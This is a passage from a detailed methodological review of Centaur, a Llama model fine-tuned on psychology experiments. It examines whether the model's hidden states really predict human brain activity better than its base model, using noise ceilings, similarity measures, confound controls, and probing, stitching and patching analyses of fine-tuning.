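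The accumbens is more relevant to how people learn. It belongs to the ventral striatum, where activity follows reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. If a player expects treasure with probability 0.5 and finds it, the error is +0.5, and if they find nothing, it is −0.5. Daw and colleagues designed the two-step task partly to study this signal. They found that it reflected both habit-like and planning-based predictions, in proportions that matched the mixture in people's choices, although they had expected it to follow habit-like learning alone.

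Centaur's hidden states predicted activity in the accumbens better than Llama's hidden states or the cognitive model did. The team found a similar pattern in the medial prefrontal cortex, which had also shown an effect in the original study of these scans. They report these comparisons for layer 20 and say the pattern was similar at all layers. The cognitive model computes prediction errors explicitly, so its lower score in the accumbens is harder to explain away than its lower score in motor regions.

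Even so, a model can score well in the accumbens without representing prediction errors. Suppose each alien's chance of giving treasure is drawn uniformly from 0.25 to 0.75, and the player knows this chance exactly. The outcome, treasure or no treasure, then correlates at 0.96 with the prediction error. Both language models have just processed text that includes the outcome, so both could predict most of a prediction-error signal without any record of what the player expected. To find out whether Centaur also represents the expectation, researchers would have to remove the effect of the outcome and test what remains.

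### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.37 can be a poor result or an excellent one, depending on how noisy the scans are. fMRI signals contain scanner noise, traces of breathing and movement, and brain activity unrelated to the task. Even a perfect model of the task-related activity could not predict these. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a model could reach. If V_signal is the variance of the predictable part and V_noise the variance of the rest, the ceiling is

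√(V_signal / (V_signal + V_noise))

A score of 0.37 is 83% of the ceiling if only a fifth of the variance is predictable (a ceiling of 0.45), but 48% if three fifths are (a ceiling of 0.77).

Researchers can't observe the two variances directly, so they have to estimate the ceiling. One way is to show several people the same material and use some people's brain responses to predict those of others. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* does this with a shared response model, fitted for each participant and scored on held-out sentences. Any part of a person's response that can't be predicted from the other people's responses counts as noise.

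Binz and colleagues include a noise ceiling in their graph for the sentence-reading analysis but not for the two-step task. A ceiling is hard to estimate for the two-step task because no two players go through the same sequence of flights and treasures. In round 20, one player may have just found treasure after a rare flight while another has lost four times in a row, so their brain responses should differ even without noise.

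Without a ceiling, the two-step scores can rank the models but can't show how fully any of them accounts for the task-related activity. Even a ceiling estimated from other people's data wouldn't be a strict upper limit for a model given the individual's history. Centaur exceeded the estimated ceiling for choices in two behavioural experiments for much the same reason.

### Reading sentences

The second analysis used scans of five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences in 20 scanning runs across two sessions. One sentence was "That is such a beautiful picture!" The researchers who made the scans had drawn the sentences from nine collections of text and chosen them to vary widely in meaning. They had predicted the brain responses with GPT2-XL, an older language model. Binz and colleagues reused that team's published code but replaced GPT2-XL with Llama and Centaur. They predicted the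 activity of the language network, a set of brain regions that respond to language, averaged over the five people.

The scores for both models peaked at around layer 20. The team see this as consistent with the hypothesis that intermediate layers hold the most information, though layer 20 is only a quarter of the way through an 80-layer model. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–Language Model Alignment*, examine the same hypothesis across 25 fMRI studies.

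Centaur scored slightly higher than Llama across layers, but the difference was not significant at any single layer. The team then pooled the layers with a weighted average, in which the difference dₗ at each layer counts for more if its standard error SEₗ is small:

pooled gain = Σₗ (dₗ / SEₗ²) / Σₗ (1 / SEₗ²)

The pooled gain was 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013 and P = 0.045. If Llama's score were 0.40, this gain would raise the share of variance predicted from 16.0% to 16.6%.

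Even this small gain is uncertain. The team cite a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran on combining estimates from different experiments, and standard pooling of this kind assumes that the estimates are independent. Layers of one network differ from separate experiments because all the estimates come from the same five people and the same sentences. Each layer also only adds to the residual stream it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. If the average included four equally precise layers, a correlation of about 0.02 between their errors would widen the interval enough to include zero, and the real correlation is probably far higher.

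In the published article, Binz and colleagues say the analysis was mainly meant to show that alignment in unrelated settings "remains intact" after fine-tuning. Losing that alignment was a reasonable concern, since training on records of slot-machine games could have damaged the representations that made Llama a good predictor of activity in language areas. The preprint did not state this purpose and used the result to support a more ambitious claim, that alignment increases, "although only marginally", even for material far from the training data.

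The sentence data suit the later purpose much better. Even if the four layers in the example shared their errors completely, the interval would run from about −0.006 to 0.019, which still rules out a large loss for these people and sentences. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that fine-tuning did little harm to Llama's match with the language network, but very weak evidence that it improved the match. The case for an improvement depends almost entirely on the two-step scans.

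### What a linear regression can detect

The team tested the regression weights on a separate block, so they can conclude that the relationship between hidden states and brain signal holds for new moments in the same person's session. A weighted sum of the hidden-state values is therefore enough to extract information related to the brain signal.

The regression doesn't identify that information, which is one of the main objections Orr and colleagues raise in *Not Even Wrong*. They argue that the scores measure a "functional correlation with the task", which both the brain and the model necessarily reflect, and that fitting hidden states to brain activity doesn't show what the components of those states represent. They also wonder whether Centaur is just predicting something like the task description.

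This objection may explain why Llama, and perhaps even the random network, scores well above zero. By itself, it doesn't explain why Centaur scores higher than Llama, because both models processed the same transcripts. Explaining that difference requires a further claim, for example that fine-tuning made task information easier for the regression to find.

A higher score for Centaur could mean that fine-tuning amplified information Llama already had. Suppose the presence of treasure accounts for 0.1% of the variance in Llama's hidden states and 2% of the variance in Centaur's. The principal component analysis might then discard this information for Llama and keep it for Centaur, even though both models contain it. The penalty on large weights can have a similar effect, because a component that varies little needs a large weight to affect the prediction. Researchers could check this by repeating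 the analysis with all components rescaled to equal variance, and with 99% of the variance retained instead of 95%.

Da Pelo and colleagues also point out that Meta has not disclosed the exact contents of Llama's training data, which may include descriptions of brain-imaging studies. Part of the predictive ability credited to Centaur may therefore have been present in the base model. Comparing Centaur with Llama largely accounts for this, since any such knowledge would be present in both models. It is also hard to see how a general description of reward areas could help predict how a particular person's accumbens responds in a given round.

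The team also fitted separate weights for each person and each region. This makes sense for prediction, because brains differ, but it means the relationship between model and brain can differ from person to person. The main analysis doesn't test whether weights learned from 93 people would work for the 94th. It also predicts only the brain from the model, not the model from the brain. A model that contains everything needed to predict a region could therefore score nearly as well even if it also contained a great deal that has no counterpart in the brain.

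In the preprint, the team assessed Centaur against the psychologist Allen Newell's criteria for a theory of cognition. They counted "Be realizable within the brain" as fulfilled because Centaur's representations predict neural activity, though they acknowledged a clear gap between the transformer architecture and the brain. This goes further than the regression supports, because a regression on hidden states can succeed whether or not neurons could carry out the steps that produced them.

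### Another test on the same scans

Da Pelo and colleagues came closest to an independent reanalysis, using scans from the same dataset. They did not have the hidden states from the original analysis, so they gave general-purpose chat models a description of the two-step task and a file of rewards, and asked them to write down an activity value for each of 14 brain regions after every decision. The instructions included an example of these values.

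The numbers the models produced correlated very highly with the human data, at 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that correlation across regions is a "relatively weak and permissive indicator" of neural plausibility. They also state that their test is not a replication and that their values can't be compared with Centaur's.

The two correlations measure different things. Binz and colleagues compared predicted and actual activity over time within each region, whereas Da Pelo and colleagues compared them across the 14 regions at each moment. Suppose that three regions usually have activity values near 5, 3 and 1. A model that predicts those values after every decision would score close to 1 on the second measure but get no credit on the first, because its predictions never change. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that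 their models may partly have reproduced this kind of stable pattern. They also chose the 14 most consistently active regions, which makes a stable pattern more likely.

Their experiment shows the risk of reading too much into a high correlation without knowing what it was computed over. It doesn't show that Centaur's score is easy to match. A direct reanalysis should be feasible, since Binz and colleagues have released the model and their code, which others could use to recompute the hidden states.

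Such a reanalysis could also test a copy of Llama fine-tuned on the same transcripts, but with random choices in place of the human ones and the outcomes adjusted to match. None of the models compared with Centaur in the original brain analyses had been fine-tuned on long transcripts of experiments, so the results can't separate the effect of learning human choices from the effect of familiarity with such text. If the new copy predicted the scans as well as Centaur does, the gain over Llama would have nothing to do with human behaviour. If it predicted them no better than Llama does, the case that fitting human behaviour improves brain prediction would be much stronger.

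## What else can produce a high similarity score

Centaur's hidden states predict brain scans from the two-step task better than Llama's do, but anything that varies together in the transcript and the brain raises this kind of score, including things that have little to do with how people decide. Researchers who compare vision and language models with brains have met the same problem, and their controls help show which rival explanations Centaur's design already excludes. The choice of measure also matters, because measures other than regression can give different answers about the same two systems.

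### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems group the same inputs, without predicting the activity of one from the other. Researchers compute the distance between a system's activity patterns for every pair of inputs, do the same for the other system, and correlate the two lists of distances:

RSA = corr over all pairs i < j of (d_A(i, j), d_B(i, j))

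Here d_A(i, j) is the distance between system A's patterns for inputs i and j, and d_B(i, j) is the distance between system B's. The formula uses only these distances, so researchers can directly compare a brain region measured at 200 points with a hidden state of 8,192 numbers.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares geometry. In its linear form it is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are matrices of the two systems' activity, with one row per input and one column per unit, and each column is shifted to average zero. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one system's pattern is a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other's.

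An invented example shows how these measures differ from regression. It uses four moments in the two-step task: treasure or no treasure, after a common or a rare flight. The variable r is +1 for treasure and −1 for none, and t is +1 for a rare flight and −1 for a common one. A brain region has two units with activity r and t, and a model has two units with activity 3r and t. In both systems, each of the four moments produces a different pattern of activity, but treasure has three times as much weight in the model as in the brain region.

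| Pair of moments | Distance in the brain region | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Differ only in treasure | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Differ only in flight | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Differ in both | 2.83 | 6.32 |

The RSA score is 0.56 and the CKA score is 0.78. A regression from the model to the brain region scores 1.00 if there is no noise, because it can scale the treasure unit down to a third. The regression score shows that the model contains all the information in the region, while the RSA and CKA scores show that the two systems weight that information differently.

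The claim that fine-tuning made Centaur's representations more similar to the brain's is partly about geometry. Applying RSA or CKA to the same hidden states and scans would therefore test it more directly than regression does.

Distances can also be misleading. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that, across many pairs of small networks trained on the same or different tasks, RSA scores did not reliably reflect which tasks the networks shared. This is because features that vary a lot dominate the distances, even when a network also computes other things. In the example above, a model with activity 3r and no record of the flight would have almost the same distances as the model in the table, except for pairs that differ only in flight.

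### When the measures disagree

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how well such measures separate families of models. They took 35 vision models, all trained on the same collection of images, and grouped them by architecture and training method. A good measure should give higher similarity within a family than between families. They scored this by

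d′ = (mean within − mean between) / √(½(variance within + variance between))

RSA reached a d′ of 3.95 and linear CKA 3.91, but linear regression reached only 2.09. In general, the more freely a measure could stretch and mix one model's units to match another's, the worse it separated the families. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in fMRI data from people looking at photographs, with regression worse at distinguishing visual areas.

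This suggests that a regression score is weak evidence of what kind of system produced it. But families that differ in design may still compute some of the same things, and a measure would then be right to place them close together. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the weak separation reflects shared solutions, limits of the method or the demands of the task. Their regression also had no penalty on large weights, unlike the one used for Centaur, so their result may not fully apply to Centaur.

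A more direct check is to create data from a known source and see whether the analysis identifies that source. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tests this with twenty vision models, each fitted to 4.5 million human judgments about which object is the odd one out. Each model in turn generated artificial judgments, and the test compared how well all twenty predicted them. Even with millions of simulated trials, the model that generated the judgments predicted them best less than 80% of the time.

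Researchers could test Centaur the same way by generating artificial scans from Llama's hidden states, adding realistic noise, and running the original analysis on them. If Centaur still scored higher than Llama on data generated from Llama, its lead on the real scans would be little evidence that its representations are more human-like.

### Shared stimuli and task structure

Two systems can also get a high similarity score when they respond to different features that happen to occur together. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a mimic effect and shows how large it can be.

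In one study, Dujmović and colleagues trained image classifiers on ten categories of photographs. One network learned from normal photographs. Others learned from photographs with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These networks classified perfectly with the pixel and near chance without it, so they had learned almost nothing about the objects. Yet when the pixel positions were arranged to mirror the distances between categories in the normal network, the RSA score between a pixel-trained network and the normal one approached the score between two normally trained networks. When the pixel positions were unrelated to those distances, the score was much lower.

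They then repeated the test with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, using a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural images did. Dujmović and colleagues had placed the patches to produce this result, so it shows that such a match is possible without estimating how often it happens. They argue that it is plausible with natural categories because cats and dogs, for example, resemble each other in shape, colour and texture at the same time.

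Switching to regression doesn't solve the problem. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) used the same macaque recordings to study a benchmark based on predicting brain responses, and concluded that accurate predictions are not a good measure of alignment.

There is similar evidence for language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Two of the main computational explanations for this match are how predictable the words are and how much the models compress information, but neither reproduced the way scores changed from layer to layer. Stable correspondences in word meaning could produce a good score without either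 predictability or compression.

In the two-step task, a win might put a coin on the screen and the word "treasure" in the transcript. Visual cortex responds to the coin and the model responds to the word, so in both systems the responses to different wins are similar, even though neither response involves learning which ship to board.

Comparing Centaur with Llama controls for part of this, but fine-tuning may still have made the difference between winning and losing more prominent. One feasible control would be to fit regression weights to scans of people who played the magic-carpet version of the game and test them on scans of people who played the abstract version. If the weights still predicted brain activity, particular words and pictures could not explain the score, but the structure shared by the two versions still could.

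### Signals that drift

Slow drifts in the fMRI signal can inflate a score when researchers randomly split neighbouring moments between the training and test sets. *Open reviews* (2025), a commentary on one of the critical papers, points out that the problem affects almost any kind of time series.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's score can depend on having test sentences from the same passages as the training sentences. They built predictors that contained no information about language, but gave sentences from the same passage similar codes and sentences from different passages unrelated codes. With randomly assigned test sentences, these codes predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did, and accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one reading experiment and 63% in another. Holding out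 whole passages instead almost reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, so that the middle layers did best rather than the early and late ones.

*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reports that the score fell from about 0.35 to about 0.10 when whole passages were held out. Drift may not explain the whole drop, because a new passage may also cover a new topic, which makes prediction harder even without drift.

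Centaur's main analysis avoids this error by testing on a separate scanning block, which makes the team's layer-by-layer comparison more reliable than many earlier ones. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, the 2026 follow-up to the work by Feghhi and colleagues, found the error in only one of 28 studies that used other brain data.

Testing on a separate block doesn't remove patterns that recur or continue across blocks. People may tire, or respond more strongly at the start of a session, and a hidden state can carry some information about how long the transcript is. In the reading data, Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages and still found that sentence position, sentence length and fixed word meanings accounted for 81% and 90% of what GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments.

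They calculated such percentages with a formula that would be just as useful for Centaur:

share accounted for = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_model

R² is the share of variance that a regression predicts in held-out data. Suppose Centaur's hidden states predict 14% of the variance in a region (R²_model), a set of simple variables predicts 10% (R²_simple), and both together predict 15% (R²_both). Centaur then adds 5 percentage points to what the simple variables predict, so the simple variables account for 1 − 5/14, or 64%, of what Centaur predicts. The 5 added points would matter more for the claim about fine-tuning. If Llama adds only 2 points to the same variables, fine-tuning has added something that those variables don't contain.

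*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* cautions that position in a text often correlates with content, as when every passage opens by introducing its topic. A simple variable such as position may therefore stand in for something the brain does process. The paper also limits its conclusions to three datasets, and notes that studies with longer stories often find that better language models predict the brain better.

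### Button presses, feedback and recorded outcomes

Distinguishing choices from feedback may be enough for a moderate score, and the difference in brain activity between them need not be large. If a region's activity averaged 1.0 at each choice and 0.2 at feedback, with a standard deviation of 0.95 around those averages, a predictor that registered only whether an event was a choice or feedback would correlate with the signal at 0.37, Centaur's peak score. Real regions will vary, and some may respond equally to choices and feedback, but the example shows that a score of this size could come from very little information.

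Event type mainly explains how high the two language models score, but it could also contribute to the gap between them. Because fine-tuning counted errors only on responses, it may have changed the hidden states before a choice more than those after feedback. Testing on a separate block doesn't rule this out, because the same events recur in every block. Researchers could rule it out by scoring choices and feedback separately, or by subtracting the average activity for each event type before calculating the correlation.

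The recorded choices and rewards are a more serious rival, because the transcript lists events that the player's brain has just produced or processed.

Previous choices and rewards could also explain part of the gap. A model needs them to predict the next choice, so fine-tuning may have made Centaur's hidden states encode them more strongly. That would still make Centaur's representations more like the brain's, since both would encode wins and losses strongly. But it would not show that Centaur updates its expectations as people do.

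Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving both models the transcript of a different participant who played the same version of the game. Since everyone made 300 choices in the same repeating order, the two sessions line up event by event, apart from any missed responses. Any similarity that remained would come from event type, the number of rounds played and the general wording, and any drop in the score would depend on the original participant's choices and outcomes.

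Researchers could then add the button press, flight and outcome from the current and previous few rounds to the regression. If Centaur still predicted more than Llama did, the remaining advantage would have to come from how Centaur combines these events. This control may be too strict in places, because a player's expectation of treasure depends on past outcomes. Removing everything that past outcomes can predict may also remove part of a real expectation signal.

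### Networks with random weights

An untrained transformer can score surprisingly well. For GPT2-XL, Feghhi and colleagues found a simpler explanation than some researchers' view that the architecture itself is brain-like. The untrained model's vectors reflect a sentence's position because the model adds a different code at each position in the text. They also reflect its length, as a side effect of a step in each layer that gives every token's vector a positive average. Summing the vectors over a sentence adds up these averages, so longer sentences get larger totals. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* confirms that simple signals of position and word rate account for more than 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explains in all three datasets.

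The sentence-length side effect probably doesn't apply to the random network in Centaur's analysis, because Binz and colleagues took hidden states at single positions and did not sum them. The random network shows roughly how much of the score requires no training, but it doesn't identify the information responsible, so it can't replace the tests with explicit variables.

The large number of dimensions in the hidden states is a weaker explanation, because a regression on pure noise would fail on a new block however many dimensions the noise had. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) provides further evidence against it by showing that correlations between language models and fMRI responses persisted after the number of dimensions was reduced and were specific to models trained on human language. Centaur's team also reduced the dimensions before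 fitting the regression.

### Matching Centaur's choices without fine-tuning

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to obtain similar results from systems that nobody would propose as models of human cognition, rather than adding controls to the original analysis. Their first test concerned choices in the two-step task.

Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose language models the spaceship story and a file describing the rewards in 150 rounds. For each decision, a retrieval system looked up the most relevant part of the file and added it to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). They then compared the models' answers with 300 human decisions. In the control, they removed the reward information for the current round.

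| Model | NLL with the reward file | NLL without current rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | not reported |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.688 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 | not reported |

All five models came close to Centaur's published value of 0.51 and did better than the published values for plain Llama (0.63) and the cognitive model (0.61). Llama 4 Maverick did not differ significantly from Centaur in an approximate test (p = 0.095), while the other four were significantly worse. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a human-like fit on this task is not unique to Centaur and does not require fine-tuning on Psych-101.

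The control changes how to interpret that conclusion. In the example of the file's format, each entry states where both ships will fly in the current round and whether each of the four aliens will give treasure. It also lists each alien's underlying chance of giving treasure, with an instruction to ignore it. A person in the experiment has none of this information when choosing, and neither does Centaur, which processes only the events before each choice.

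Outcomes can predict a choice even though they come after it, because players try to pick the better option. Suppose one alien gives treasure 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the player picks the better one in 80% of rounds. In rounds where only one alien would give treasure, it is the better one 90% of the time. A model that always predicts that the player will choose the alien that would give treasure will therefore be right in 74% of these rounds (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), without learning anything from earlier rounds. If it gave that alien a probability of 0.74, its NLL would be 0.57, within the range of values in the table.

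Without the current rewards, the two models tested fell almost to the chance level of 0.693. Plain Llama had done better, at 0.63, using only transcripts of what people had chosen and won so far. The procedures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern suggests that the retrieval models fit well because they had information about the current round, not because they were generally good at predicting people.

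The NLL values also measure something slightly different from Centaur's. Da Pelo and colleagues could not consistently obtain the models' probabilities, so they collected 150 answers per decision and counted how many matched the person's choice. They used temperature zero, a setting at which a model is supposed to give its most probable answer every time. Hosted models still vary a little at this setting, but the frequencies need not reflect the model's probabilities. If a model gives one ship a probability of 0.6, it might name that ship in all 150 answers. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call their comparisons with Centaur descriptive.

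The test supports the claim that very different processes can produce similar NLL values. A system that looks up the current rewards and a system that continues a person's record can have NLLs only 0.03 apart. But the test isn't evidence that Centaur's own fit comes from such a look-up.

### Generating brain activity from a prompt

In the second test, the models also wrote activity values for 14 brain regions after each decision, and these correlated with human values at 0.86 to 0.93. The prompt probably explains much of this correlation. It contained two complete sets of example values, one for each step of a round, with high numbers for visual areas and low ones for the thalamus and accumbens. In the first-step example, the occipital fusiform gyrus, a visual area, has a value of 3.39 and the right accumbens has 0.55. In the second-step example, the values are 3.29 and 0.61.

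The two examples correlate at 0.89 across all 14 regions. If real decisions resemble the examples about as closely as the examples resemble each other, a model could score about 0.89 by copying one example 300 times.

The table below shows the effect with invented numbers for four regions and four decisions. The model gives the same profile for every decision. The person's accumbens is more active in decisions 2 and 4.

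| Region | Model, every decision | Person, 1 | Person, 2 | Person, 3 | Person, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual area A | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Visual area B | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Caudate | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Accumbens | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Correlation across regions | | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The average correlation is 0.98 because visual areas are always more active than the accumbens in both columns. But the model's value for the accumbens stays at 0.5, while the person's varies between 0.2 and 0.8. The model predicts which regions are more active in general, but not how activity differs from one decision to the next.

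Da Pelo and colleagues also report large errors in the size of the predicted values, despite the high correlations. Two simple additions would show how much the models contributed beyond the examples. One is to score the example profiles themselves as a baseline. The other is to subtract each region's average activity before calculating the correlations, which would leave some correlation if the models tracked individual decisions.

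Even a good result on that test would not establish where the information came from, because the prompts included rewards that the players had not yet seen. As it stands, the experiment doesn't undermine Centaur's scores, because a constant profile can't raise a correlation calculated over time within each region.

A stronger challenge to Binz and colleagues would repeat their calculation and change only the predictors. If a short list of event types, recorded choices and outcomes predicted the held-out blocks as well as Centaur's hidden states do, there would be little reason to attribute the score to anything more human-like. The list could also explain the gain from fine-tuning only if accounting for it removed Centaur's lead over Llama.

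## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Centaur's lead over Llama on the brain scans must come from something that fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning may have added new representations, such as a running estimate of each alien's value that Llama never computes. Or it may have left the representations mostly the same and changed the readout, so that answers now depend on information that Llama already had but didn't use.

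Centaur predicted brain activity better than its base model even at the earliest layers tested, so fine-tuning must have altered the hidden states well before the end of the network. If it had changed only the last few layers, the hidden states before them would be identical in the two models, and so would their brain-prediction scores. The altered hidden states need not contain new information. Fine-tuning could have made existing information more prominent, or carried it to the position in the text where the team recorded the hidden states.

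The better behavioural fit is even easier to get without new information. Suppose people choose one of two options in 80% of rounds, and a model always gives that option a probability of 0.55. Its NLL is 0.64. If training only makes the model more confident, raising that probability to 0.80, the NLL falls to 0.50. The difference of 0.14 equals Centaur's average lead over Llama on new participants. Nobody has shown that Centaur's lead arose this way, but researchers could check by multiplying all of Llama's log-odds by one fitted constant and measuring how much of the gap remains. Rescaling the output this way wouldn't change the brain-prediction scores, so it can't fully explain what fine-tuning did.

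### Probes, stitching and patching

Researchers use three main tools to tell a new representation from a new readout. A linear probe is a small classifier that they train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself alone. A probe for rare flights in the two-step task would compute

P(rare flight | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, and w and b are weights that researchers fit on some rounds and test on others. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may still not use it. Researchers can also train a probe on the base model and apply it to the fine-tuned one. If it works equally well there, both models encode the information in much the same way.

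Model stitching combines the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of another. This works without further adjustment when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Suppose the base model's lower layers record treasure as 0.2 and its upper layers multiply this by 5, giving log-odds of 1 in favour of repeating the last choice. If fine-tuning raises the log-odds to 2, the upper layers may now multiply by 10, or the lower layers may now record treasure as 0.4. The complete fine-tuned model gives the same answers either way, but a hybrid of the base model's lower layers and the fine-tuned model's upper layers would give log-odds of 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

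| Lower layers | Upper layers | Log-odds if the readout changed | Log-odds if the hidden state changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 1 | 1 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 2 | 2 |

Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run one model (the donor), store its hidden states, and then run the other (the recipient) on the same text, replacing its hidden states with the donor's at one layer and at certain positions. The effect is

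share transferred = (patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)

A share of 1 means the replaced states account for the whole difference between the two models. In the two-step task, researchers could replace only the states at the words that report the treasure, or only those at the point where the model predicts the next choice.

### When answers get worse and the information stays

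*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes the most thorough use of these tools on this question. It compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues.

The models had to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Laubrock measured how well the answers separated the two kinds of text by

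d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the share of AI-human text pairs in which the model gives the AI text the higher "AI" score. The function z converts this share to a point on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and a negative d′ means the model tends to give the human text the higher score.

Linear probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for summaries. A d′ of 1.35 corresponds to putting 83% of pairs in the right order. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which corresponds to putting only 24% of pairs in the right order. A general bias towards answering "human" can't explain this, because it would shift the answers for all texts alike and leave their order unchanged.

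Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model at chance, that would reduce the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50% to about 41%. The d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version, but it fell under all three wordings of the prompt in only eight of those.

Laubrock trained a probe on one version of a model and applied it to the other. At the positions of the text itself, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. So the models still encoded the texts in much the same way, but had reorganised the states from which they answered.

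Classifiers that only counted words did as well as these probes or better, so the information was already available from word counts. The result shows that models can fail to use simple cues, whether or not they have any deeper representation of authorship.

Stitching also showed that this change in readout extended beyond the last layers. In Apertus, an open Swiss model with 32 layers, supervised fine-tuning lowered d′ on the textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. A hybrid with the first eight layers of the base model and the remaining 24 of the fine-tuned model had a d′ of 0.59, while the reverse hybrid had a d′ of −0.50. The early layers therefore determined whether d′ was high or low, although both hybrids' scores fell outside the range between the two original models, so stitching itself had some effect on the judgments.

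Patching at layer 16 located the change at the positions after the text, which contain the question and the cue for an answer. Replacing the states at those positions transferred the whole difference, while replacing the states of the text had no effect in either of the two models tested. A changed readout can therefore begin early in the network and involve many of its layers, as later positions collect information from earlier ones.

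This matters for Centaur because the team recorded hidden states just before each choice, where the model forms its answer, and again after feedback. The brain score before the choice could improve because fine-tuning taught the model to use information there that Llama already held elsewhere in the transcript.

### When the representations do change

The second judgment in the study was whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes decoded the truth at or near the highest measurable d′, 4.54, in all six base models, but several of these models answered badly. Post-training largely corrected their answers. The base models seem to have encoded whether the city and the country belong together, without taking the "not" into account. In both base models tested, a probe trained on statements without a negation scored false negated statements as truer than true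 ones. After fine-tuning, such a probe scored the true ones higher.

Laubrock then replaced the hidden states for the statement in four base models with those from the post-trained model, leaving every other position and all later layers unchanged. The last column shows the largest share of the improvement that this replacement transferred at any layer.

| Model | d′ of answers before | d′ of answers after | Largest share from the statement's states |
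|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 45% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 19% |

In OLMo 2, most of the repair came from a new representation of the statement, which the base model's unchanged upper layers could use correctly. This held even when the question came after the statement, so the new representation did not depend on the model seeing the question first. In Apertus, most of the repair came from the positions after the statement. The two Gemma results are less certain because the base models rarely gave either expected answer.

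Authorship judgments also showed some change in representation. In the lower layers of Apertus, exchanging the internal states for the text between the two versions accounted for roughly a quarter to two thirds of the difference between them, depending on the layer and the direction of the exchange. In OLMo 2, it accounted for none of the difference. Similar training can therefore change the representation in one model and mainly the readout in another, and its effect on a single model can vary between judgments. Centaur and Llama would need to be tested directly to find out which applies to them.

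Because Centaur is Llama plus adapters, a good first test would be to stitch layers from the two models together. If a model with Llama's first 20 layers and Centaur's last 60 predicted people's behaviour as well as Centaur does, the changes in the first 20 layers would not be necessary for Centaur's better fit to behaviour than Llama's. Any improvement in brain score at those layers would then need another explanation.

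### A small training signal

The study's training experiment is the part closest to Centaur. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with low-rank adapters on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in some conditions added about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles. As in Centaur's training, only the answer in each judgment contributed to the training loss.

With correct labels, d′ on new articles was 4.28, compared with −0.30 without the added judgments. Probes decoded authorship about as well as before, so the answers improved much more than the information available to the model. On chat messages, the same training lowered d′ to −0.58. The model still treated the features that mark AI writing in news as signs of AI, although in chats they indicate human writing. Its answers to individual chats correlated at 0.68 with a probe for news authorship that Laubrock had fitted in the base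 model. Fine-tuning had apparently connected the answers to a signal that was already present.

Something similar could have happened in Centaur. Llama's hidden states may already have contained much of the information that predicts a person's next choice, and fine-tuning may mainly have trained the model to use that information in its answers. This would fit Centaur's clear gains on games like those in its training data and its weaker or absent gains elsewhere, though other explanations fit these results too.

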